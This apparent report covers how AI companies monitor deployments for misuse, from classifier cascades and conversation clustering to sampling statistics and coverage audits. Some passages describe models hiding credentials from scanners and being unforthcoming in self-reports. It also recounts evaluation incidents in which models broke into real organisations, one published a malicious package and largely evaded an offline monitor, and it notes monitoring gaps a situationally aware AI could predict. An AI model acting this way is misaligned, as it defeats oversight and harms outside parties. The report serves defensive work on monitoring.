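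An extra layer of this kind runs beside the first classifier, and a conversation goes forward if either flags it. Shared blind spots do reduce recall in this arrangement. In the invented deployment, the classifier misses 6 harmful conversations a day. If self-assessment catches 94% of harmful conversations regardless of what the classifier does, about 5 of those 6 will reach a person, after allowing for the model reviewer's own misses. If it has the same blind spots as the classifier, none will. The extra layer also sends up to 100,000 more false alarms a day to the model reviewer, which passes on about 1,000, enough work for 14 more human reviewers. The company would be almost doubling its review team to catch between 0 and 5 more harmful conversations a day. It can estimate how many by testing self-assessment on known harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

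The objection is more serious when the model itself is misbehaving. A model that has been deceived by a user may still recognise the deception when asked about it, but a model that deliberately disguised a credential from a scanner has less reason to report itself honestly. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", the answers helped a separate monitor less on their own than when it could also read the reasoning behind them. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming with the user, even though their reasoning reveals more. For this kind of harm, using a separate model that reads the reasoning and the actions is better than relying on the model's own short verdict.

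## Reviewing patterns across conversations and accounts

A cascade scores conversations one at a time, so it can miss harm that is visible only across many of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. People who defend computer systems ask such questions every day, so a reviewer who saw only one of the conversations would be right to clear it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds cases in which users coordinate across accounts or repeatedly probe the safeguards.

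Weak evidence from several conversations can add up quickly if each piece is independent, but it rarely is. Suppose 1 in 100,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask a certain question. An account where it appears has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of belonging to an attacker. If four such questions appear and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 20⁴, or 160,000, and the chance is 62%. But a student on a security course who asks one of the questions will probably ask the others. If each question after the first only doubles the odds, the chance after all four is about 1 in 625. Reviewing across conversations then flags many more students than attackers, and somebody has to tell them apart.

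A reviewer can also make one decision about a whole group of conversations. Suppose 5,000 conversations from many accounts follow the same spam template. One reviewer would need 69 working days to read them all, but could read 30 chosen at random in two and a half hours. If all 30 belong to the scheme, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the group does. Up to 500 conversations could still be innocent, so the sample justifies investigating the accounts but not closing them all.

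### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic had built to find such groups without knowing in advance what to look for. It works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and extracts features, such as the language, the number of turns and a short summary of what the user wants.
2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts summaries with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then forms *k* groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of *k* centre points, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats. This reduces the total of ‖*x* − *μ*‖² over all conversations, where *x* is a conversation's position and *μ* is the centre of its group.
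3. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a description.
4. The groups themselves go into larger groups, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map or a tree, and can sort them by features such as size, growth or the scores of safety classifiers.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the first step. At that price, processing the invented deployment's 10 million daily conversations would cost about $4,900, slightly less than paying people to read the cascade's queue of 1,085. But the estimate is based on about 100 conversations per group, which would give 100,000 groups a day. An analyst who spent five seconds on each title would need 23 working days to get through them, so the sorting and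 the broader topics matter.

Clio's privacy protections have four layers. The model leaves private details out of the conversation summaries, and then out of the group descriptions. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final output from 5,000 conversations, though they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

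For safety work, Anthropic drops two of these layers, the minimum group size and the final check, and links the results to individual accounts so that it can find the ones responsible. Users' privacy then depends mainly on how few employees can see the results and what they may do with them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct heading out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84% across 18 headings, which they attributed partly to Claude's reluctance to handle the material and partly to overlapping headings. Neither figure measures the share of harmful conversations that Clio would catch, because the test counts every misfiling equally. A drug recipe filed under dangerous medicine counts as the same error as one filed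 under cookery, although an analyst would still investigate the dangerous medicine heading.

In real traffic, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that their users were working together, and removed them. Clio also found accounts that shared an elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it found several schemes that a search for matching text would have missed. Anthropic did not ban anyone just because their conversations appeared in a group. That was sensible, since about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there, or 150 in a group of 5,000.

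Grouping can also show where a classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged its conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If game statistics caused 5% of the 100,000 false alarms in the invented deployment and people read every flag, correcting this error would free 69 reviewers. If a model reviewer already filtered the flags, the same correction would remove only about 50 cases a day from the human queue.

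The 2024 results come from Claude 3 models, which are long out of date. By August 2025, Anthropic was using Clio to measure how people use Claude and to inform its safeguards. It used separate methods to follow accounts and investigate serious misuse. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced systems that look for patterns across requests and raise alerts automatically, so the search no longer depends on an analyst noticing a strange group on a map.

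### Summarising one account

Clio is good at finding many accounts that do the same thing, but reviewing a single account with varied activity requires another method, such as hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to judge the account as a whole. Anthropic has used this method to monitor possible cyber misuse and Claude's control of computers, and to spot automated influence operations, whose individual messages may look acceptable.

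A person would need 40 hours to read an account with 400 conversations of 1,500 words each. If a model summarizes each conversation in 75 words and then condenses the resulting 30,000 words to 400, the reviewer can read the result in under two minutes.

But each round of summarising can lose details. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of two rounds, it reaches the reviewer 81% of the time. If the case depends on four such details and the losses are independent, all four reach the reviewer only 43% of the time.

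Details that matter only in combination with other conversations are probably the easiest for a summary to lose, because nothing in their own conversation marks them as important. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 of Clio's conversation summaries by hand. They found 98% accurate for 100 conversations that a classifier had flagged and 93% for 100 random ones, a gap that may be due to chance. The usual error was omitting some of the requests in a long conversation with several topics, and the model tended to keep the more harmful ones. That priority is sensible for a single conversation, but it may omit the harmless-looking requests that make up a split-up attack. A team can reduce the loss by asking for particular facts in the first round of summaries, such as which organisations the user named, and by linking every statement in the final summary to the original conversation.

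Grouping conversations and summarising accounts cover different gaps:

| How the harm is distributed | Grouping similar conversations | Summarising each account |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts make the same request | Likely to reveal it | Each account may look ordinary |
| One account takes many different steps | The steps fall into different groups | Likely to reveal it |
| Different accounts take different steps | Unlikely to reveal it | Unlikely, unless other evidence links the accounts |
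| One account has one harmful conversation | Unlikely to reveal it | May reveal it if the summary keeps the detail |

### Searching agent records

Teams can use tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout to search the full text of long agent records for a particular kind of event, instead of summarising the records. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used Inspect Scout to look for faults in tests of AI agents, such as a broken tool or an answer that the agent could find without doing the task. They built scanners, in which a language model checks each record against written instructions. Another group used Docent on 21,730 agent runs and found a bug that leaked test data.

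Mohl and colleagues' scanners found faults that unaided human reviewers struggled to identify, but the scanners missed other faults, and their performance varied considerably between tests and models. The human graders could see the scanners' output when they labelled the final test set, so automation bias may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

A little evidence also supports searching full records instead of summaries. Mohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding complete agent transcripts raised an automated auditor's recall from 83.3% to 91.7%. Those percentages would fit 10 and 11 faults out of 12, so the difference could be a single fault. The benefit was inconsistent on a second benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available.

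All this work concerned test runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the scanners would raise in live traffic.

### What investigators add

Once software has found a suspicious group or account, people have to work out who is behind it, what they are trying to do and whom they have harmed. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows that much of this information can't be found in any single conversation.

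The owner of an account used in an attack may also be a victim. In one case, attackers stole a company's AI access key, which lets software use a model on the company's account, and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. A reviewer who judged only the conversations might have banned the company and left the attackers free to use another stolen key.

Investigators can also connect accounts that don't resemble each other. Anthropic found several clusters of activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliates seemed to use different tools and methods, so a system that groups similar conversations could easily have put them in separate groups. Anthropic's analysts concluded from the affiliates' approaches and aims that they were part of one operation.

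Outside evidence helps to identify the people responsible. Anthropic linked another operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, by comparing the operator's language, methods and choice of targets with public reports. Anthropic no longer considers the skill of an attack a reliable clue to whether a state was behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. The investigators also identified more than 20 organisations targeted by the operation. A company needs such a list to warn victims, and Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

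Even good evidence of innocence can mislead reviewers. One attacker claimed to have been paid $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security faults to two companies they had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who took such a payment as proof of honest security work would have cleared the account.

An investigation can be more useful than the same time spent on the queue. Suppose an investigator takes ten working days to close an operation that produces 10 harmful conversations a day and would have continued for another 30 days. Closing it prevents 300 harmful conversations. In ten days of ordinary review, the same person would read 720 flagged conversations from the cascade and recognise about 45 harmful ones. The investigation's advantage is smaller if the operators return with new accounts, or if ordinary review would have led to the same bans. Closing the operation barely reduces the reviewers'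 workload, because about 1,000 of the 1,085 conversations in the daily queue are false alarms.

Investigators often arrive after the damage. In one breach that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

### Data that the provider may not keep or read

Privacy limits human review even when a company has plenty of reviewers. Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers once it has replied. Software can screen each request as it passes through, but it can't compare a request with last week's, and reviewers have nothing to read afterward. Anthropic left customers with such agreements out of its Clio analyses.

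There are exceptions for flagged content. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. These exceptions don't help with an attack in which every request looks harmless, since nothing triggers a flag.

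On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention. Axios reports that Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer investigates.

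Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September and opened it as a public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them. Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider's on some platforms, analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Each alert becomes a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers and which the customer's security staff can load into their existing tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

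In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, people still help confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Many customers told the company that these reviewers had to be their own employees, because rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security managers now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

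The arrangement therefore moves the bottleneck to customers without removing it. Suppose half the traffic in the invented deployment comes from 2,000 business customers of equal size, and each reviews its own share of the cascade's flags. The provider then needs about 8 fewer reviewers, while each customer receives about two flags a week, which together take ten minutes to read, and sees a truly harmful conversation about once every seven weeks. The total reading time is the same, but 2,000 organisations now need someone trained and available, and few of those people will see enough real cases to become good at recognising them.

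Customers, however, can settle with a phone call much of what a provider's reviewers would have to guess. They can find out whether the person asking about software weaknesses is an employee with permission to test them, whether an agent was supposed to open a certain database, or whether anyone in the company made the requests at all.

The provider can no longer learn from human review. Its staff can't compare the conversations behind similar alerts at different customers, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train classifiers. Unless customers report their verdicts, Anthropic won't know how many of the alerts were false. Sending alerts to the customer is also a poor safeguard when the customer is misusing the model. Restricting the service to eligible organisations should make such misuse less likely, and under OpenAI's design the provider can still act on the category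 and severity of an alert.

### Harm that forms no pattern

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. This is because k-means has to put every conversation into some group. A lone request for help with a biological weapon may end up among 99 questions about biology coursework, in a group whose title describes the coursework. If a model rates the other 99 conversations 1 out of 5 for concern and this one 5, the group's average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues leave every group below 1.75 out of their chart of concerning groups to keep it readable.

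Sampling also makes small operations look like isolated events. If an operation has 60 conversations among the day's 10 million and the company runs Clio on a random million, the sample will include only about 6 of them, which is probably too few to form a recognisable group. If someone divides an attack between two companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern, however carefully it monitors its own traffic. With a 30-day retention limit, steps taken six weeks apart are never in the record together.

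Suppose 70 of the 100 harmful conversations a day belong to repeated schemes and 30 are isolated. Perfect pattern analysis would find the 70 but could miss all 30, even if one of them were the most dangerous conversation of the year. Finding the isolated conversations depends on scoring each conversation separately and reading some unflagged traffic.

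## Sampling the traffic that nothing flagged

In the invented deployment, the classifier misses 6 of the day's 100 harmful conversations and the model reviewer misses about 9 more, so the cascade lets through about 15. People can find them only by reading some of the traffic that the software let through.

### Why flagged cases can't reveal the misses

A team that reads only flagged conversations can measure its software's precision but not its recall. Suppose reviewers confirm 68 harmful conversations in a day's queue of 1,085. The queue would look the same whether the software had missed 15 others or 1,500. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. If doctors take biopsies only from patients with a positive screening test, nobody learns how many of the other patients were ill.

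Comparing the monitor with another source of reports helps only if that source catches different cases. OpenAI reports that its monitor for internal agents flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. If 40 of 100 incidents are obvious, and the monitor catches all of those and half of the other 60, its recall is 70%. Measured only against reports from employees who notice just the obvious incidents, its recall would appear to be 100%.

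The bias also affects training. If engineers retrain a classifier only on conversations that people have read, and people read only what it flagged, its misses never enter the training data. A classifier that mistakes specialist biology for coursework will keep doing so.

A company may sample unflagged traffic to estimate how much harm its monitoring software misses, or to find harmful conversations. For an estimate, the team must know each conversation's chance of being selected, but to find cases it can read wherever harm seems most likely. Finding one harmful conversation can be far more useful than just closing one account, because engineers can then search the rest of the traffic for similar conversations.

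### What a clean sample rules out

Most random samples of unflagged traffic contain nothing harmful, so a team needs to know what a clean sample proves. If a share *p* of the conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

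*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a team reviews 3,000 random unflagged conversations and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful conversations is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The review takes 42 reviewer-days, and the result is still consistent with up to 10,000 harmful conversations a day, although the software actually misses only 15.

To rule out a rate of missed harmful conversations above 1 in a million, reviewers would have to read 3 million unflagged conversations and find none harmful. At 5 minutes each, that is 250,000 hours of reading, or about 190 years' work for one reviewer. They would probably find some harmful ones anyway, because the software misses about 1.5 per million, or four or five in 3 million.

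The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation in the sample. If they recognise 80%, the limit rises to 3 / (0.8*n*), or 1 in 800 for a sample of 3,000. A clean sample provides no evidence about kinds of harm that reviewers can't recognise, or about traffic outside the monitoring system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes METR's finding that Anthropic's internal monitoring entirely missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts.

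The rule of three doesn't apply when software chooses which transcripts people read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If those 50 were a random sample of the flags and all proved harmless, up to 6% of the flags, or 6,000 a week, could still be harmful. But software picks the most concerning ones for people to read. This is a sensible way to find harmful cases, but without a separate random sample, reviewers can't put an upper limit on how many of the unread flags are harmful.

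### Dividing the sample between groups

Harmful conversations are much more common in some parts of the unread traffic than in others. The table also includes conversations that reviewers read and cleared, assuming that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read and never judge a harmless one to be harmful.

| Group | Conversations a day | Harmful ones | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
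| Classifier did not flag | 9,899,907 | 6 | 1 in 1.65 million |
| Classifier flagged, model reviewer cleared | 99,008 | 9.4 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Human reviewer cleared | 1,017 | 17 | 1 in 60 |

A random sample of 3,000 conversations from everything the software let through would contain 0.005 harmful ones on average. A team of 42 that read such a sample every day would come across a harmful conversation about every seven months. If all 3,000 came from the conversations that the model reviewer had cleared, the average would be 0.28 a day, about 60 times as many, and the team would come across one every three or four days.

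Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a second-stage filter that removes common false positives before people see the flags. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also loses most of the true positives.

The best place to look is among the conversations that reviewers have already cleared. Rereading all 1,017 takes 14 reviewer-days and would find about 14 harmful ones if the second reader's mistakes were unrelated to the first's. A company with a little spare reading time should probably start there, although rereading these conversations corrects the reviewers' mistakes and not the software's.

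In stratified sampling, a team draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum. It multiplies the share of harmful conversations in each sample by the size of the group, then adds up the results. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the team can use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The number to read from each group is proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

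where *N* is the size of the group and *p* is its share of harmful conversations.

For the two groups that the software let through, this comes to about 7,700 and 960. Out of 3,000 readings, 2,666 should therefore go to conversations that the classifier did not flag, and 334 to those that the model reviewer cleared. The smaller group gets 11% of the readings although it has only 1% of the conversations. The larger group still needs most of the readings because a tiny error in its rate, multiplied by almost 10 million, makes a large error in the total. Someone who wanted to find harmful conversations, rather than estimate the total, would put all 3,000 readings into the smaller group.

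Even the best allocation of 3,000 readings doesn't give a useful estimate. The true number of harmful conversations is 15 a day, but its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 158 a day, compared with 227 for a simple random sample.

Limits on single groups are more informative. If people read 3,000 conversations that the model reviewer cleared and find none harmful, the reviewer is probably discarding no more than 99 harmful ones a day. It passes on 85 harmful ones a day, so its recall is probably at least about 46%. Finding none in 3,000 conversations that the classifier did not flag would show only that the classifier probably misses no more than 9,900 a day.

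Having the model reviewer read the sample first doesn't solve the problem. If it also checked a random 1% of the conversations that the classifier did not flag, it would find one harmful conversation about every 18 days. It would also send people about 990 false alarms a day, nearly doubling their queue.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing each group's rate in advance. A team usually starts with a guess or a small pilot sample. If the pilot finds nothing harmful in a group, the formula assigns that group no readings, so the team should set a minimum number of readings for each group.

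For people who study records of AI systems, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests sampling cases that barely passed or failed a threshold, had extreme scores, or had scores that varied widely between repeated attempts. It also suggests sampling agent runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. To cover more cases, reviewers can read only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. The team should count these cases as partly read, because the rest of the transcript may still contain a problem.

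### Weighting an uneven sample

Importance sampling gives conversations that seem more likely to be harmful a higher chance of selection. To correct for this, each harmful conversation that reviewers find is counted as 1 divided by its chance of selection. One that had a 1% chance therefore counts as itself and an estimated 99 others that nobody read.

Suppose four reviewers spend a year on such a sample, reading 288 conversations a day. They split the conversations that the model reviewer cleared into two groups, the 10,000 a day that scored just below its threshold and the 89,000 a day that scored lower.

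| Group | Chance of selection | Read in a year | Harmful ones found | Each counts as | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, near the threshold | 1% | 36,500 | 22 | 100 | 2,200 |
| Cleared, lower score | 0.1% | 32,485 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier did not flag | 0.001% | 36,135 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 105,120 | 23 | | 3,200 |

The team estimates that the software misses 3,200 harmful conversations a year, or about 9 a day. Without the weights, the team would conclude that 23 of 105,120 conversations are harmful and that the software misses more than 2,000 a day.

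The margin of error is about 6 a day either way, and much of it comes from one conversation in the lower-scoring group. If the reviewers had found two there, the estimate would have been almost 3 a day higher.

The zero in the last row is even less certain. A single find there would have added 274 a day to the estimate. By the rule of three, 36,135 clean readings give an upper limit of about 820 misses a day in that group. Such estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but in almost every year this team would find nothing there, and its estimate would omit the 6 conversations a day that the classifier misses. The team should report the 9 a day as an estimate for conversations the model reviewer cleared, and give only the upper limit for the rest.

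### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A model can label far more conversations than people can, but its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to measure and remove that bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

estimate = average machine label in a large sample − average of (machine label − human label) in a small sample.

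They trace this formula to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. It works even if nobody knows how the model reaches its verdicts.

The method could help a company estimate what share of its account bans are mistaken, which it can't work out from appeals. Suppose a model checks 100,000 random bans and labels 12% of them mistaken. People and the model then both check another 1,000 random bans, and the model labels 110 mistaken while people label 100. The model's rate in the small sample is one percentage point too high, so the corrected estimate for all bans is 11%.

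The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*D*/*n* + *V*/*N*),

where *n* is the size of the small sample, *N* is the size of the large one, *D* is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, and *V* is the variance of the machine labels. If the model and the people disagree on 30 of the 1,000 bans, the margin is 1.1 percentage points. With the human labels alone, it would be 1.9 points, and people would have to check about 2,900 bans to get it down to 1.1.

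This gain disappears when harm is rare. Among the 99,000 conversations that the model reviewer clears each day, 1 in 10,500 is harmful. If another model labels all of them and wrongly calls 1% harmful, its mistakes vary far more from one conversation to the next than harm itself does, so the margin of error is about ten times as wide as with human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight, *λ*. Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the machine labels are biased, and that a suitable *λ* makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone. For very rare harm, the best weight may be close to 0, in which case the machine labels add almost nothing.

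A small sample can also make the margin much too narrow. Suppose people read 1,000 of the 99,000 cleared conversations and agree with the machine about every one. *D* is then 0, and the formula gives a margin close to zero. By the rule of three, the machine could still be wrong about 1 conversation in 333, or about 300 of the 99,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee this formula only for large samples and provide other intervals for small ones, which a team looking for rare harm should use.

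Prediction-powered inference therefore works better for common problems, such as mistaken bans or minor rule violations, than for the 15 seriously harmful conversations.

### Samples chosen to improve the classifier

In active learning, people label the examples a classifier is least certain about, so the labeled examples don't represent the traffic as a whole. Suppose people label 1,000 conversations that scored close to 50% and find that 480 are harmful. That 48% rate applies only to conversations with scores near 50%. A team that applied it to all 10 million daily conversations would expect 4.8 million harmful ones a day.

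Labels collected through active learning can't be used to measure the classifier's recall, because they overrepresent borderline requests and leave out the ones it confidently misclassifies. If the classifier gives a request for help with a biological weapon a score of 1%, active learning won't select that request for labeling, and the next version of the classifier will probably make the same mistake.

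Weighting can correct this if the selection is partly random. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) combines active selection with machine labels. The method chooses which of several models should label each case, given what each model costs to run. It then selects cases for human labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty, and weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. As with the simpler method, the margins of error are reliable only for large samples.

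Weighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of selection, because the weight would be 1 divided by 0. A team that trains its classifier this way should therefore also pick some conversations entirely at random, and record each conversation's probability of selection when it draws the sample. The team usually can't reconstruct these probabilities later, because the classifier will have changed.

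### Anthropic's cyber evaluations

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered three of its four evaluation incidents, in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while being tested on their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. These were evaluation runs, not customer traffic, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its released models have.

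Anthropic's offline monitoring covered some of its internal traffic at much higher rates than the rest. According to the Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, one monitor checked 25% of prompts and completions (the model's replies) where a common coding agent might take an action with serious effects. The rate was 0.2% for other internal traffic with signs of tool use. Anthropic also sampled 0.02% of all traffic, but described this sampling as inconsistent.

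A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), states that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic with the 0.2% rate. It is unclear whether this refers to the three incidents, a separate one during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, or both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms the general point, stating that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but for most only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

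If each of the three incidents was a single unit with an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the chance of catching at least one was

1 − 0.998³ ≈ 0.6%.

A 95% chance of including at least one of the three incidents would have required a sampling rate of about 63%. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. If the unit is a whole run, the 0.2% sample had a 1.2% chance of including at least one of the six.

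The chance of sampling part of a run depends heavily on what Anthropic counted as a unit. The Risk Report's wording, "internal API traffic", suggests single requests to the model, while the later post refers to a sample of transcripts. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. If a run made 1,000 requests, a 0.2% sample of requests would include about two of them, with an 86% chance of including at least one.

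Sampling a request is useful only if the monitor then detects the problem. An offline monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcripts flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of those by Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If each run had 1,000 requests and flags were independent, a 0.2% sample would produce at least one flag in 63% of runs like Opus 4.7's and 2% of runs like Mythos 5's.

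A published sampling rate therefore means little unless the company also states the unit. GovAI recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which would partly solve this problem.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching a well-chosen group of runs instead of sampling. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it identified all three incidents by the following day. A random sample of 3,000 of these runs would have had an 88% chance of missing all six bad runs. The sample would have needed about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

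But the search depended on choosing the right group. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Random sampling could have helped if staff had looked for unexpected internet access instead of break-ins, because a small sample is often enough to find a common fault that makes rare harm possible. If 1% of the runs outside the group had such access, 300 random transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

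### Random audits as a deterrent

Sampling might also discourage misuse if users know about it and have something to lose. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random conversations out of 10 million a day and recognise 80% of the harmful ones. A harmful conversation then has a 0.024% chance of discovery. Someone who weighs the gain against the risk would be deterred only if the loss from discovery were more than 4,000 times the gain. A fraudster who makes $10 from a conversation would have to fear losing over $40,000, but a banned user may need only a few minutes to open another account.

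Repeated misuse increases the risk. After *k* harmful conversations, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − (1 − 0.00024)ᵏ.

The chance of detecting an operation through random sampling is about 21% after 1,000 conversations and reaches 95% only after about 12,500. An operation that large would probably attract attention sooner through its repeated patterns or complaints from victims.

Random audits are more promising for business customers, because they could lose a contract. The company can also sample each customer separately, so that every customer is checked regardless of the total volume of traffic. Suppose it reads 10 random conversations a month from each of its 2,000 business customers, excluding those whose data it isn't allowed to read. This takes about nine reviewers on duty each day. If a quarter of a customer's conversations are harmful and reviewers recognise 80% of those,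 the audit has an 89% chance of catching that customer within a month. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is under 1%.

Random sampling is useful against misbehaving models mainly because nobody can predict which outputs will be checked. Anthropic's Risk Report concedes that its monitoring leaves gaps that "a sufficiently situationally aware AI" could in principle predict. The company also doesn't monitor steps in which the model uses no tools. thezvi objects to leaving any area completely unmonitored and proposes that every output, however harmless it seems, have a small random chance of being checked. This seems right even if the chance of punishment has no effect on a model, because no kind of output would be certain to escape monitoring. But random checks won't stop a model from doing serious damage in a single step.

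The value of a late discovery depends on the harm. If a scam has run for a week and would otherwise continue for another month, discovering it still prevents most of the damage. If someone asks a question about a weapon and uses the answer that night, reading the conversation the next morning may only help the police investigate.

The malicious package from the Anthropic evaluation was online for about an hour, so even a review the next day would have been too late to keep it off the 15 systems. Late discovery still helped the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach. They had not detected the break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April, and could begin to repair the damage after Anthropic notified them on 27 July.

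## Testing whether the automated review works

Random sampling rarely turns up the harmful conversations that monitoring software misses. A team can learn more, with less reading, by testing the software on cases where the team already knows the correct answer. But these tests don't cover traffic that never reaches the software, so the team should first check that all traffic reaches it.

### Listing every route to the model

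People and programs reach a model through the company's own app, the interface for outside developers, cloud resellers, staff tools, safety evaluations and the platforms where contractors rate answers. For each route, a team can compare how much text the model produced, according to computing or billing records, with how much the monitoring examined. It can also send a harmless test message that the classifier should flag and check whether the flag reaches the reviewers' queue.

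Suppose this comparison shows that the monitoring never receives 300,000 of the invented deployment's 10 million daily conversations. If harm is as common in those conversations as elsewhere, they include 3 of the 100 harmful ones, and the cascade's recall falls from about 85% to 82%. But people who want to misuse the model may prefer a route where nobody stops them. If 50 of the 100 harmful conversations were among those the monitoring never receives, recall would be 42%.

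*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside attempt to measure coverage. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

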